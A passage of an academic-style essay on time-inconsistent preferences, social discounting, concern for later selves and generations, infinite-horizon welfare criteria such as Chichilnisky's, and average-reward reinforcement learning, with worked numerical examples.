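Eden (2024), in *The Irrelevance of Intergenerational Altruism for Social Discounting*, argues that parents' concern for their children raises the children's weight in the total, but grandparents' concern for the parents raises the parents' weight just as much. Likewise, if δ = 0.9 and an agent has an endless line of earlier selves with equal weight, every step gets a total weight of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, so the sum no longer favours later steps. If each self instead has 0.95 times the weight of the one before, u_s gets a weight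 of 19 × 0.95^s, which is ordinary discounting at 0.95.

This helps to explain the lopsided weights of 1, 0.05 and 0.0475. All the selves before step 0 agree with the self at step 0 about the future, so we can add what they want from step 0 on to its share. The self at step 0 then has a weight of 19 and the next self has 0.95, a ratio of 20 to 1. The consistent agent therefore gives its present self the same large weight as it would if it discounted all its selves, past and future, at one constant rate.

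Eden estimates how much this matters for real populations, whose growth has varied. If society gives all generations equal weight, concern for descendants changes the annual discount rate by at most 0.01 percentage points. If it leaves out past generations, the change is about 0.25 percentage points for benefits 25 years away, and larger if it also discounts later generations. Double counting is therefore a serious problem mainly for a sum that starts today and covers only the near future.

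### Putting the selves on one scale

We can infer from a self's choices how it ranks its options, but not the scale of its V_t. If we multiplied every number in V_1 by ten, the second self would choose exactly as before, but it would have ten times as much influence on W. Giving the selves equal weights is therefore meaningful only once their values are on a common scale.

So far, we have assumed that each self gives its own present utility a weight of 1. We could instead scale the selves so that each has the same total weight. Suppose the agent lives for three steps with δ = 0.9. The first self's weights add up to 2.71, the second's to 1.9 and the third's to 1. If we divide each V by its total and add the results, u_1 counts 2.3 times as much as u_0, and u_2 counts 4.8 times as much. Without scaling, these figures are 1.9 and 2.71.

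We cannot work out which scale is right from choices alone. Comparing one person's selves is not much easier than comparing different people if the person has changed, even though the selves share a body and many memories. The formulas also assume that the selves agree on how good each step is and differ only in how they discount it, so they do not fit a novelist who at thirty wants to be writing at sixty, but at sixty wants to garden.

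*When Does Social Discounting Favor the Young?* (2026) finds that scaling matters in practice too. In a model of working life and retirement, the overall comparison between young and old favours the old under one way of fixing the scale and the young in the largest group of directly comparable cases. Without a rule for linking the separate groups, the model gives no overall comparison. A discount rate alone therefore does not determine whose interests a policy puts first.

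Part of Caplin and Leahy's argument holds despite this problem. Changing a self's scale by a positive factor has the same effect as changing its weight, and every set of positive weights makes W more patient than the first self. So we can say that the agent should be more patient without a common scale, though we need one to say how much more.

### Who sets the weights?

Many values of γ satisfy both consistency and unanimity. An agent with δ = 0.9 could use any factor above 0.9, including 1 if its life is finite. With γ = 1, it would weigh all steps equally, as Ramsey wanted, and would need to give each later self only a tenth of the first self's weight. If the selves also discount the past at δ, Feng and Ke show that γ can be anything between δ and 1/δ, which is about 1.11 for this agent. With γ above 1, the agent would favour later steps over earlier ones.

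Equal treatment doesn't settle which of these to choose, because equal weights on the selves usually give the steps unequal weights. If each self discounts the past and the future by a factor of 0.9 per step over eleven steps, the middle step gets a total weight of 8.4 and the first and last get 6.9 each, because the middle is closer to the selves on average. With no last step, equal weights also make many sums infinite, so some economists rank endless futures by averages, as in *The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions* (2025).

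Caplin and Leahy suggest observing how people choose on behalf of others, such as parents deciding for their children. But parents choose from their own point in time and with their own discount factors, so their choices may reflect what they want rather than a fair compromise among the child's selves. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) notes that in studies of climate policy, researchers generally pick the discount rate themselves. They cannot ask unborn people, and they do not usually ask the living. Someone who chooses γ for a single agent is in much the same position, because they cannot ask the agent's later selves.

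The choice of γ matters a great deal over long periods. With δ = 0.9, agents with γ = 0.91 and γ = 0.99 both count every self and never abandon a plan. But the agent with γ = 0.91 gives utility fifty steps away less than 1 per cent of the weight of utility now, while the agent with γ = 0.99 gives it about 60 per cent.

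## Can caring about one's later well-being cause inconsistency?

An agent that adds up the values of all its selves judges them from outside. But a self may already care how well off its successors will be, so its own V_t depends partly on theirs. Galperti and Strulovici (2013), in *The Logical Consistency of Time Inconsistency*, argue that anyone who cares about their later well-being in this way will have time-inconsistent preferences, even if they give no special weight to immediate rewards.

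### A holiday in two weeks

Galperti and Strulovici imagine that you have just won a trip to Hawaii that starts in two weeks. Suppose the trip will be worth 100 units when it comes, nothing else matters, and you discount by a factor of 0.9 per week. Today V_0 = 0.9² × 100 = 81, and next week V_1 will be 90, although nothing enjoyable happens that week.

We can read the 81 in two ways. In the first, today's self adds up only the moments it expects to live through, so next week contributes nothing, as if next week's self could not look forward to the trip the way today's self can. In the second, today's self cares about next week's overall well-being, so V_0 = u_0 + 0.9V_1, which is also 81. But then today's self cares about the trip only because next week's self does. Galperti and Strulovici see no reason why today's self should not also care directly about the self who will be in Hawaii.

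They therefore let V_t depend on u_t and on the values of all later selves. For example, V_0 might be u_0 + 0.5V_1 + 0.25V_2. On the day of the trip V_2 = 100, so V_1 = 50 and V_0 = 25 + 25 = 50. The trip is worth as much two weeks ahead as one week ahead, because today's self counts two later selves who benefit from it.

### Why a consistent agent looks only one period ahead

Galperti and Strulovici prove that if every self judges the future by the same rule, the agent is dynamically consistent if and only if V_t depends on nothing but the present step and V_{t+1}, and rises with V_{t+1}. Three periods are enough to see why. With the weights from the holiday example,

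- V_3 = u_3
- V_2 = u_2 + 0.5V_3 = u_2 + 0.5u_3
- V_1 = u_1 + 0.5V_2 + 0.25V_3 = u_1 + 0.5u_2 + 0.5u_3.

The first self counts period 3 twice, once directly and once because the second self cares about it. Suppose the agent can give up 10 units in period 2 to gain 15 in period 3. The first self values this trade at −5 + 7.5 = 2.5 and plans to make it, but the second self values it at −10 + 7.5 = −2.5 and refuses.

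Suppose each self puts weight *a* on the next self's well-being and weight *b* on the well-being of the one after. The second self then counts period 3 *a* times as much as period 2, while the first self counts it (*a* + *b*/*a*) times as much. They agree only if *b* is zero.

The general proof works without sums. If the next self would find any two futures equally good, a consistent agent must also find them equally good today. V_{t+1} therefore contains everything about the future that matters to the agent.

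This result assumes that a self cares about later moments only through the well-being of later selves. If a self can also care about the moments directly, it can care about distant selves and still be consistent. For instance, the exponential discounter in the holiday example could have

V_0 = u_0 + 0.45u_1 + 0.45V_1 + 0.405V_2.

Since V_1 = u_1 + 0.9V_2, this comes to u_0 + 0.9u_1 + 0.81V_2, the same value as before. So a consistent person can care directly about how well off they will be in two weeks, and not only about how that affects next week, as long as they don't give period 2 more total weight than their next self would accept.

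The argument also works only if V_1 measures how well off you will be next week. If V_1 is only an opinion about which plan is best, as on Samuelson's view, today's self has no additional well-being to count.

### How concern for later selves produces present bias

Suppose a self's concern for its successors shrinks by a constant factor α with each step, and a number κ sets how much this concern matters compared with present utility:

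V_0 = u_0 + κ(αV_1 + α²V_2 + α³V_3 + …)

Here κ has nothing to do with the hyperbolic curve. To find how much each moment counts, write A_0 for the sum in brackets and A_1 for the same sum one step later. Then A_0 = α(V_1 + A_1), and V_1 = u_1 + κA_1, so

A_0 = αu_1 + α(1 + κ)A_1.

The next step's utility therefore gets a weight of κα in V_0, and each further step multiplies the weight by α(1 + κ). This is quasi-hyperbolic discounting with βδ = κα and δ = α(1 + κ), so

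α = δ(1 − β) and κ = β/(1 − β).

For the saver with β = 0.7 and δ = 0.95 a year, α is 0.285 and κ is about 2.33.

| Years ahead | Direct weight on well-being, κα^t | Routes by which utility counts | Total weight on utility, βδ^t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.665 | 1 | 0.665 |
| 2 | 0.190 | 2 | 0.632 |
| 3 | 0.054 | 4 | 0.600 |
| 4 | 0.015 | 8 | 0.570 |

Utility three years ahead contributes to well-being in that year, V_3, which affects today's self by four routes: directly, through V_1 alone, through V_2 alone, and through both. The number of routes doubles with each extra year, so the total weight on utility falls by only 5 per cent a year after the first, while the direct weight on well-being falls by more than 70 per cent a year.

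An agent that cared only about V_1, with the same weight of 0.665, would be an exponential discounter with weights of 0.665, 0.442 and 0.294. This agent and the saver are equally reluctant to give up utility now for utility next year, but the saver cares more about everything after that. Economists usually describe the saver as a patient person who marks down the whole future by 30 per cent, but the same weights also fit an impatient person who has added some concern for more distant selves.

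Sáez-Martí and Weibull had already derived this equivalence in *Discounting and Future Selves* (2002), and published it in a journal article in 2005. They point out that when β = 1/2, κ equals 1, so the weights on later well-being fall by the same factor from the start. Later selves get more weight than this if β is higher, and less if it is lower.

In *A Theory of Intergenerational Altruism* (2017), Galperti and Strulovici show that present bias appears whenever V_0 rises with the well-being of every later self or generation, whether or not the V's are added up. Their example is a grandmother who thinks her son should leave more to his daughter. The son counts his daughter's well-being once, but the grandmother counts it twice, once directly and once through its effect on her son's well-being. In his position, she would keep as much for herself as he does.

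The weights on utility can also vary. If extra well-being matters less to the present self when later selves are already well off, bad news about the distant future makes the present self more willing to sacrifice now. Galperti and Strulovici prove that, under their other conditions, trade-offs between steps are independent of what happens at other steps only when discounting is quasi-hyperbolic.

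When life has a last step, concern for later selves can even make δ greater than 1. With κ = 3 and α = 0.3 a day, β is 0.75 and δ is 1.2, so the next three days have weights of 0.9, 1.08 and 1.30. Someone facing a colonoscopy would then prefer to have it tomorrow rather than today, but no later than tomorrow, because a later date means more selves dread it. When tomorrow comes, they will want to put it off another day. With the same weights, they would rather wait several days to open a fine bottle of wine than open it today.

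### Reversals that concern cannot explain

Galperti and Strulovici suggest that we can understand any departure from exponential discounting as concern for well-being beyond the next period. But Sáez-Martí and Weibull show that this concern sometimes has to be negative. The direct weight on well-being two periods ahead (V_2) is the total weight on that period's utility (u_2) minus the part that comes through next period's well-being (V_1), which is the square of the weight on u_1. The direct weight is therefore negative when the total weight on u_2 is less than that square.

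The agent whose sliding horizon covers only the present step and the next one gives u_1 a weight of 1 and u_2 a weight of 0, so its direct weight on V_2 is 0 − 1² = −1. It cares about its next self, who cares about u_2, so to be indifferent to u_2 it would have to want the self after that to be badly off. Such negative weights, which Sáez-Martí and Weibull call "spite", are a poor explanation of why someone ignores the future.

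The direct weights are never negative if the discount from each step to the next stays the same or gets milder with distance. The hyperbolic curve 1/(1 + 0.2k) meets this condition. Its weights on utility at steps 1 and 2 are 0.833 and 0.714, so the direct weight on V_2 is 0.714 − 0.833² = 0.02. Some similar-looking curves do not meet it. If the weight on utility is 1 for the present and 1/(0.5 + k) after that, the weights at steps 1 and 2 are 0.667 and 0.4, and the direct weight on V_2 is 0.4 − 0.667² = −0.04.

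### Three generations and a cake

Pearce (2008), in *Nonpaternalistic sympathy and the inefficiency of consistent intertemporal plans*, studies generations that share a cake and care about one another's well-being. According to Galperti and Strulovici, Pearce proved that if each generation chooses for itself, some other division of the cake would always be better for them than the one they reach.

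For example, suppose three generations share a cake of size 12, with logarithmic utility and the weights of 0.5 and 0.25 used above. The second generation takes twice as much as it leaves to the third. The first generation would prefer those two to get equal shares, but it cannot control how they divide what it leaves, and its best choice is to take half the cake.

| Shares of the three generations | V_1 | V_2 | V_3 |
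|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 4, 2 (each chooses for itself) | 2.83 | 1.73 | 0.69 |
| 5.7, 3.9, 2.4 (a binding agreement) | 2.86 | 1.80 | 0.88 |

All three would gain from the agreement, although the first two would eat less. If each generation cared only about the next one, with the same weight of 0.5, they would eat about 6.9, 3.4 and 1.7. No agreement could then help one generation without hurting another, because the second would divide its inheritance as the first wanted. But the second and third generations would get less cake than they do when the first cares about both of them, so in this example the wider concern makes the outcome inefficient but leaves the later generations better off.

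Pearce left open whether the generations fail to coordinate or have conflicting aims. Galperti and Strulovici conclude that the generations' aims conflict. Here the first and second generations disagree about how to divide the last 6 units, and would still disagree if each knew what the other would do.

### Looking back from retirement

Unlike the selves discussed so far, each self in *Past and Future* (Ray, Vellodi and Wang, 2024) values past consumption as well as present and future consumption, and discounts both the past and the future. A person choosing today also gives weight to how later selves will feel, including what they will regret.

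An earlier version, *Backward Discounting* (2017), gives a special role to one later self, such as the self at retirement. Suppose a person discounts the past and the future at 2 per cent a year, will retire at 70, and gives equal weight to their current self and their self at 70. The current self wants pleasures sooner, but the self at 70 will remember recent pleasures better than old ones, so it wants pleasures before retirement to come later. Combining the two selves' preferences gives the following annual discount rates.

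| Age | Rate the person plans at 30 to use | Rate the person uses at that age |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.76% | 0.76% |
| 50 | 0% | 0.39% |
| 60 | −0.39% | 0.20% |
| Just before 70 | −0.76% | 0% |
| After 70 | 2% | 2% |

At 30, the person plans to make large sacrifices in late middle age. When the time comes, they are less willing to make them because they always favor their present self. This is present bias, even though each self discounts the past and the future at constant rates.

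The model also predicts that people become more patient until they retire and then suddenly less so, because the two selves no longer conflict after 70. A hyperbolic discounter who applies the same curve at every age shows no such pattern. Ray and colleagues cite two studies, from 2002 and 2004, in which people were most patient in middle age. This fits the model, but people's savings, debts and remaining years of life also change with age, and any of these could affect how patient they seem. The prediction also depends heavily on the extra weight given to one later self. Ray and colleagues say that their main results generally fail without it.

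They suggest that this weight could come partly from the influence of parents, whom people may use as a picture of their own later selves. If so, they would expect more saving where family ties are strong. From 1980 to 2013, national saving averaged between 28 and 42 per cent in Japan, South Korea and China, compared with 16 to 23 per cent in the United States, Britain, France and Germany. This is weak evidence, because it covers only seven countries, which differ in many other ways.

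### Concern or weakness?

Some present bias may therefore come from caring about later selves rather than from temptation. Researchers cannot tell how much from people's choices between streams of consumption, because every pair of values for β and δ, with β below 1, corresponds to exactly one pair for α and κ. Someone whose β is 0.7 because cake tempts them makes the same choices as someone whose β is 0.7 because they care about all their later selves. Researchers cannot tell the two apart by their demand for commitment either, since both can foresee that they will change their minds.

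The implied weights give some reason for doubt. With β = 0.7 and δ = 0.95 a year, the saver's direct weight on their well-being ten years from now is less than 0.00001. They care about that year almost entirely through a chain of selves who each care mainly about the next few. This is hard to see as concern for all one's later selves, and it fits badly with the large direct weight that Ray and colleagues give to retirement.

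The experiments on reversals raise another difficulty, because temptation explains two of their findings more easily than concern for a later self's overall well-being does. Such concern should not depend much on what the later self will be consuming, but estimates of β are lower for food than for work. Galperti and Strulovici also expect β to move closer to 1 when the steps are shorter, since a brief pleasure contributes little to overall well-being, yet in one experiment a delay of only a few hours removed much of the bias.

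An experiment that changed how people think about the future might help show whether inconsistency comes from caring about later well-being or from temptation. Galperti and Strulovici interpret κ as how vividly a person imagines their later well-being, and suggest that campaigns about smoking or climate change could raise it. In the savings example, raising κ from 2.33 to 2.45 with α fixed would raise β from 0.70 to 0.71 and δ from 0.95 to 0.98, so people should become more patient mainly about distant trade-offs. A treatment that only weakened temptation would raise β and leave δ unchanged.

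Galperti and Strulovici think their theory weakens the case for paternalism. If a self has already taken all its successors into account, its inconsistency is not a sign of irrationality, and a planner has less reason to overrule it. They acknowledge that a planner might still want to give later selves more weight, and the weighted sum behind the β = 1 criterion does this consistently. But the case for commitment does not depend only on irrationality, since the three generations who share the cake make no mistakes and would all gain from a binding agreement.

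## Can every period count when there is no last period?

An agent that knows it has N steps can weigh them equally by giving each a weight of 1/N. As N grows, that weight shrinks towards zero, so this method fails when there is no last step. Giving every step a weight of 1 fails too, because 0.5 units of utility per step forever and 0.6 units per step forever both add up to infinity. Most economists therefore use weights that shrink fast enough to have a finite total, as in exponential discounting.

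### An early stretch settles every comparison

Suppose utility at each step lies between 0 and 1, and one stream scores higher than another by an amount d. Changes after step n can move each score by at most the total weight of the later steps. Because the weights of all the steps have a finite total, the weight of the later steps shrinks towards zero as n grows. Once it is below d/2, no changes after step n can reverse the ranking.

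For example, an agent with δ = 0.9 prefers a stream of 0.6 at every step to one of 0.5 at every step. It keeps this preference even if, after 23 steps, the better stream is 0 from then on and the worse one is 1. Greater patience only raises the number of steps needed, to 239 with δ = 0.99 and 2,397 with δ = 0.999.

The same thing happens to an agent that adds up the values V_t of infinitely many selves. The strong Pareto principle requires it to give every self a positive weight. If the values are bounded, a finite number of early selves then determines the result of each comparison. Pitis calls this a "finite prefix dictatorship" and considers it not much better than the first-period dictatorship in Ferejohn and Page's theorem.

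The word "dictatorship" is a little strong. The length of the stretch depends on the two streams, so no fixed group of selves decides every comparison, and a gain to the millionth self still breaks a tie. But once the early selves have a clear preference, all the later ones together cannot outweigh it.

In *An axiomatic approach to sustainable development*, Chichilnisky (1996) objects that discounting makes the distant future almost worthless. At 5 per cent a year, a loss in 200 years counts about a 17,000th as much as the same loss today. Chichilnisky concludes that preventing the earth's destruction 200 years from now would be worth no more than an apartment, if measured by lost output. The apartment figure is too low, since a 17,000th of even one year's world output is more than a billion dollars, but a few billion dollars is still very little for preventing the earth's destruction.

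### Equality against the Pareto principle

In its fullest form, equal treatment means that rearranging the steps of a stream makes it neither better nor worse. When there is no last step, this contradicts the strong Pareto principle. If a stream alternates between 0 and 1 and the first 0 is raised to 1, the new stream is better under strong Pareto, but it is also a rearrangement of the original, so equal treatment implies that the two are equally good.

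| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | … |
| After | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | … |

One self gains and nobody loses, so by the Pareto principle the new stream is better. But both streams contain infinitely many 0s and 1s, so we can produce the new one by rearranging the old. We move the 1 at step 2 to step 1, every later 1 two steps earlier, and every 0 two steps later. Each step of the new stream then receives exactly one utility from the old, so under full equality the two streams are equally good. Therefore no ranking can satisfy both principles, even if it uses no numbers and leaves most streams unranked.

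A weaker kind of equality allows only finitely many steps to change places. Such swaps cannot turn the first stream into the second, so this weaker equality is compatible with the Pareto principle. The overtaking criterion satisfies both. It ranks one stream above another if its running total eventually stays ahead. But it leaves some pairs of streams unranked. If one stream runs 0.5, 0, 1, 0, 1, … and another runs 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …, the first alternates forever between half a unit ahead and half a unit behind. Asheim and colleagues note that rankings of this kind can cover every pair of streams only by using non-constructive mathematics, so nobody can write out a complete one.

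We can also weaken the Pareto principle. *The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions* studies ranking by long-run averages, with a Pareto condition that guarantees an improvement only if everyone gains by at least some fixed amount. Raising a single 0 to 1 leaves the average at 1/2, so the contradiction disappears. However, long-run averages do not satisfy full equality, because rearranging the alternating stream to run 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, … lowers its average to 1/3.

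The measure in *The existence of anonymous, stationary, monotone social welfare functions satisfying restricted dominance* does satisfy full equality. It is based on how many generations fall below each rational number. It rises when one generation gains if all but finitely many others are better off than that generation was, by some fixed margin. For example, it rises when a single generation at 0.2 gains and everyone else has 0.8. It does not change when one of the 0s in the alternating stream gains, because infinitely many others remain at 0.

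### Giving both the present and the far future a say

Chichilnisky does not ask for full equality. Instead, two axioms rule out opposite extremes:

- No dictatorship of the present: an early stretch must not settle every strict comparison.
- No dictatorship of the future: the distant part of the streams must not settle every strict comparison regardless of what comes before.

The ranking must also cover all streams and place a stream higher whenever any generation gains. A discounted sum fails because the present alone determines how it ranks streams. A long-run average depends only on the distant future, so a million years of misery at the start would not change it. Maximin fails because it ignores gains to anyone but the worst off.

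Chichilnisky's solution is to add two rules that each fail separately. If utility settles down to some level in the long run, we can write the criterion as

W = (1 − θ)(1 − δ)(u_0 + δu_1 + δ²u_2 + …) + θ × (long-run level of utility).

The factor 1 − δ turns the discounted sum into a weighted average, so both parts are on the same scale. The number θ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the far future. Chichilnisky proves that every continuous criterion satisfying the axioms has this general form if the rate at which it trades one generation's utility for another's does not depend on how well off those generations are. The weights in the discounted part need not fall at a constant rate.

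Chichilnisky (2010), in *Sustainable development*, illustrates the difference with a forest that dies out unless people start protecting it early. Suppose they can cut it down and live at 0.9 for a hundred steps and at 0 for ever after, or protect it and live at 0.6 for ever. With δ = 0.9, the discounted averages are 0.90 for cutting and 0.60 for protection. Cutting adds nothing to the far-future part, so its total is 0.90(1 − θ), while the total for protection is 0.60. Protection therefore scores higher under the criterion if θ is above one third.

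Some streams, such as the alternating one, never settle at a long-run level, so the criterion needs a further rule to assign them one. This rule can also be unfair. *Intergenerational Choice* (Baryshnikov and Chichilnisky, 1999) describes a far-future term that depends only on even-numbered generations. Suppose the even numbers stand for the generations that will live if no large meteorite hits the earth, and the odd numbers for those that will live if one does. A criterion with this term satisfies both axioms but ignores the far future of everyone who would live after an impact.

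Baryshnikov and Chichilnisky prove that no criterion of this type can protect the far future of every endless group of generations. We can choose more such groups than an infinite list could hold, with any two sharing only finitely many generations. Their far futures do not overlap, so each would need its own share of a finite total weight. But at most ten groups can each have more than a tenth of that weight, at most a hundred can each have more than a hundredth, and so on, so all the groups that get a share would fit in an infinite list.

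One proposal is to protect only groups connected by cause and effect. If we draw possible histories as a branching tree, a criterion can give some weight to the far future that follows each event in the tree. This would protect people living after a meteorite impact, but not an arbitrary group such as everyone born in a prime-numbered year.

### When waiting always looks better

Chichilnisky's criterion can leave an agent with no best plan. Suppose every step is worth 0.6, but at one step of its choice the agent can accept 0.1 to raise all later steps to 0.65. With δ = 0.9, the later gains are worth 0.45 at that step, less than the 0.5 given up, so an ordinary discounter never makes the sacrifice. An agent with θ = 0.1 also cares about the long-run level, which rises from 0.6 to 0.65 no matter when the agent makes the sacrifice.

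| When the agent makes the sacrifice | W |
|---|---|
| Now | 0.6005 |
| After 10 steps | 0.6034 |
| After 20 steps | 0.6045 |
| Never | 0.6000 |

Each delay raises W towards 0.605, but an agent that delays forever gets the worst result. Asheim and colleagues show that the same problem arises in Ramsey's model of national saving. An agent that reapplies the criterion at every step will never make the sacrifice.

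Foresight does not help in this example. Each self wants to wait if some later self will make the sacrifice, and to make it now if none will. If some self would make it, no later self would, because otherwise that self would wait. But then the next self, with no later self to rely on, would also make it, which is a contradiction. If no self would make it, every self would want to, which is also a contradiction. So no set of fixed choices is an equilibrium. Lattimore and Hutter's proof that an equilibrium exists does not apply, because it requires the far future to have hardly any effect on any self's value.

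The saving model does have an equilibrium, but it may leave the far future no better off. If each generation expects its successors to save like ordinary discounters, the economy will approach the same long-run level whatever the present generation does, so the present generation has no reason to save more. Asheim and colleagues also find better equilibria, in which each generation preserves a larger stock of capital as long as all earlier ones did. These equilibria work like the personal rules a present-biased person uses to stick to a plan.

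An agent can stay consistent by keeping its original weights, but then the weight on the discounted part is multiplied by δ at every step while the weight on the far-future part stays the same. With θ = 0.1 and δ = 0.9, the discounted part's share of the total weight falls from 90 per cent at the start to about 4 per cent after fifty steps, so the agent ends up caring almost entirely about the far future.

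A discount rate that falls towards zero can restore a best plan. If the discounted part gives step s a weight of 1/s² instead of 0.9^s, the agent in the example does best to make the sacrifice at step 21. By then, each step has at least 91 per cent of the weight of the one before, and further delay loses more than it gains. Chichilnisky (2010) reports a similar theorem for renewable resources, and cites surveys in which people discounted projects 100 years away at about 2 per cent a year and those within five years at 15 per cent or more. But people who start the falling rate again each year will not keep to their plans.

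### Averaging over the states an agent visits

Reinforcement learning, which trains artificial agents by reward, has a different way of treating all steps alike. Some agents have tasks with no natural end, such as routing internet traffic. If an agent could follow any policy, one policy would have the highest discounted value in every situation. Most large tasks limit the agent to simpler policies, and then one policy may be better in some situations and another in others. Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019), in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, ask how much each situation should count. They see no reason to favour the starting situation, since the agent may never return to it.

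They suggest weighting each situation, or state, by how often the agent is in it. Suppose the agent follows a fixed policy, which depends only on its present state, and the share of time it spends in each state settles down to the same figure wherever it starts. Let r̄ be its average reward per step and J the average of V over all the states, weighted by those shares. In each state, V is the immediate reward plus δ times the expected V at the next step. If we choose a state at random according to the shares and let the agent take one step, the chance of finding it in each state stays the same. The average V at the next step is therefore also J, so

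J = r̄ + δJ, and hence J = r̄/(1 − δ).

Every reward gets the same total weight, as in a sum over infinitely many earlier selves. Here that weight is 1/(1 − δ). For any given δ, the policy with the highest J is therefore the one with the highest average reward, so discounting does not affect the ranking. Naik and colleagues note that this result holds for any discount function whose weights have a finite sum, which excludes the hyperbolic function.

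A version of their main example shows how the average can differ from what a self wants when it chooses. An agent repeatedly comes to a fork and goes left or right, and each route takes five steps to return to the fork. The left route pays 1 on its first step, and the right route pays 2 on its fifth. With δ = 0.8, the values are:

| Route taken every time | V at the fork | Second step | Third step | Fourth step | Fifth step | Average |
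|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1.49 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 1.19 | 1.00 |
| Right | 1.22 | 1.52 | 1.90 | 2.38 | 2.97 | 2.00 |

The self at the fork prefers the left route, but the right route gives twice the average reward. An agent that always picks the action with the highest discounted value goes left every time. It would go right if δ were above 0.84, but this threshold depends on how long rewards take to arrive, which designers usually do not know in advance. Naik and colleagues therefore recommend maximising average reward directly.

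### The first day of play

Pitis tests this approach on the Procrastinator's Peril. Under a fixed policy, each self's V is 3.0 if the agent always works and 1.0 if it always plays, so J is higher for constant work. But the first self prefers to play once and then work, which it values at 3.2. Later selves still get 3.0, so no self is worse off. Choosing constant work therefore violates the Pareto principle.

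Discounting does matter in this case, because work and play have different discount factors. These no longer determine when the agent acts, but they still determine how much each aim counts. J equals the average reward from play divided by 1 − 0.5, plus the average reward from work divided by 1 − 0.9, so each unit of reward from play counts as 2 and each unit from work as 10. If the agent maximised average reward without these weights, it would always play, since play is worth 0.5 a day and work only 0.3.

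J ranks constant work and playing once equally, because one day has no effect on a long-run average. The agent misses the better plan because it considers only fixed policies and has no way to break the tie. The tie is also hard to break fairly. Playing for two days and then working gives the first two selves 3.18 and 3.20, and playing for three days gives the first three selves 3.06, 3.18 and 3.20. All these selves do better than under constant work, and the Pareto principle does not determine which of them should have the extra play.

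The early days differ from later ones only because few selves come before them. A later day of play gives the self that has it a gain of 0.2, but reduces the total value for earlier selves by up to 2.2. The first day has no earlier selves, so play on that day causes no such loss. The argument behind J leaves out this advantage because it treats the agent as if it had always existed.

### Limited commitment and fading preferences

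Pitis proposes two compromises. One is to let a self commit the agent to its plan for N steps, then have the current self make a new plan with the original weights. The first self loses little from this, because it hardly cares about the distant future. If the agent plays once and then works for 30 days, the first self is better off than under constant work, whatever happens next.

In the Procrastinator's Peril, the agent then plays on the first day of every N days. With N = 30, the selves that play value their future at 3.19, but a self four days before the next day of play values it at only 2.83. The average across all the selves is 2.93, slightly less than the 3.00 from constant work. The first self in each 30-day block decides for the whole block, and most of the selves in it would prefer constant work.

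The other compromise, which Pitis calls historical discounting, lets the influence of past selves fade gradually. Let y_i be the current weight of aim i, δ_i its discount factor, δ a discount factor for the agent as a whole, and w_i the weight that the current self would give the aim if it started afresh. After each step, the agent updates its weights by the rule

new y_i = η × y_i × δ_i/δ + (1 − η) × w_i.

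The number η, between 0 and 1, sets how much the past counts. With η = 1, the weights change as they do for a fully consistent agent, and the first self decides everything. With η = 0, each self starts afresh and the agent procrastinates. For values in between, the weights combine the wishes of all selves so far, and more recent selves count more.

Suppose η = 0.95 in the Procrastinator's Peril, with δ = 0.9 and both fresh weights equal to 1. The weight of work stays at 1. The weight of play falls to 0.95 × 0.5/0.9 + 0.05 = 0.58 on the second day and settles at about 0.11. The agent plays only if this weight is above 0.6, so it plays once and then works forever. It is also much less rigid than the consistent agent. After ten days, it would go to a festival worth more than 2.8 units, whereas the consistent agent would go only if the festival were worth more than 107.

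Pitis also tries a case in which the agent's preferences change. Over the first ten steps, the agent gradually stops caring about the original kind of play and comes to value occasional play instead. Occasional play has the same discount factor as work, 0.9, and is worth 0.5 only if the agent has not played in the previous nine steps. The table shows what the agent does for several values of η and how the first self values the result.

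| η | What the agent does | Value to the first self |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Plays for 5 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.635 |
| 0.50 | Plays for 3 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.932 |
| 0.90 | Plays once, works for 14 steps, then plays every 10 steps | 3.105 |
| 0.98 | Plays once, works for 50 steps, then plays every 10 steps | 3.198 |
| 1 | Plays once, then works for ever | 3.200 |

With η = 0.90, the first self loses only 3 per cent of what it would get from full commitment, and the agent still adapts to its new preferences. The table omits the value to later selves, but we can calculate it from the formula for J because their two aims have the same discount factor. Playing every tenth step gives an average reward of 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.32, so the average later self values it at 3.2, compared with 3.0 for constant work. Full commitment therefore gives the first self about 0.1 more, but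 gives infinitely many later selves an average of 0.2 less each.

This is a strong argument against full commitment in this example, but the example favours the argument because the first self has little stake in the distant future and is hardly affected by what the later selves want. If the first self cared as much about step 1,000 as about step 1, it could lose a great deal when its influence faded.

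### Numbers that nobody has justified

Pitis gives no principle for choosing N or η. The effect of both also depends on the length of a step. With η = 0.9, the factor that multiplies old preferences halves in about seven steps, which is a week if the agent chooses daily and seven years if it chooses annually.

Pitis also leaves open the overall discount factor δ, which makes no difference to a fully consistent agent. It matters with historical discounting because the agent adds new weights of a fixed size to the old ones. Suppose η = 0.85 in the Procrastinator's Peril. With δ = 0.9, the weights on the second day are 0.62 for play and 1 for work, so the agent plays again. With δ = 0.5, they are 1 for play and 1.68 for work, so the agent chooses work.

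Chichilnisky's θ has the same problem. The axioms rule out only giving zero weight to the present or the far future, so θ could be one in a million or one half. In the forest example, people with θ = 0.3 would cut the forest down and people with θ = 0.4 would protect it.

Part of the difficulty comes from assuming that there is no last step. Chichilnisky accepts that life on earth will end and uses an endless future partly because nobody knows when. An agent could instead weight each step only by the chance of reaching it. If there is a 1 per cent chance of ending after each step, the weights are 1, 0.99, 0.99² and so on. An early stretch of steps still determines the result of every comparison, but later steps count for less only because they may never happen. The agent then has to estimate a probability instead of choosing θ, and it still has to decide between selves that disagree about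 the steps it does reach.

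## Should an agent heed values it will hold only later?

An agent's present and future selves can disagree even if none of them discounts the future, because they may care about different things. For example, a novelist at thirty may want to be writing at sixty, although by then she will prefer to garden. No choice of discount factor will settle this conflict.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes a harder case. A young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless his wife agrees to revoke it, and he makes her promise never to agree, even if he asks her to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. By middle age he has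 lost them, and he asks her to revoke the document.

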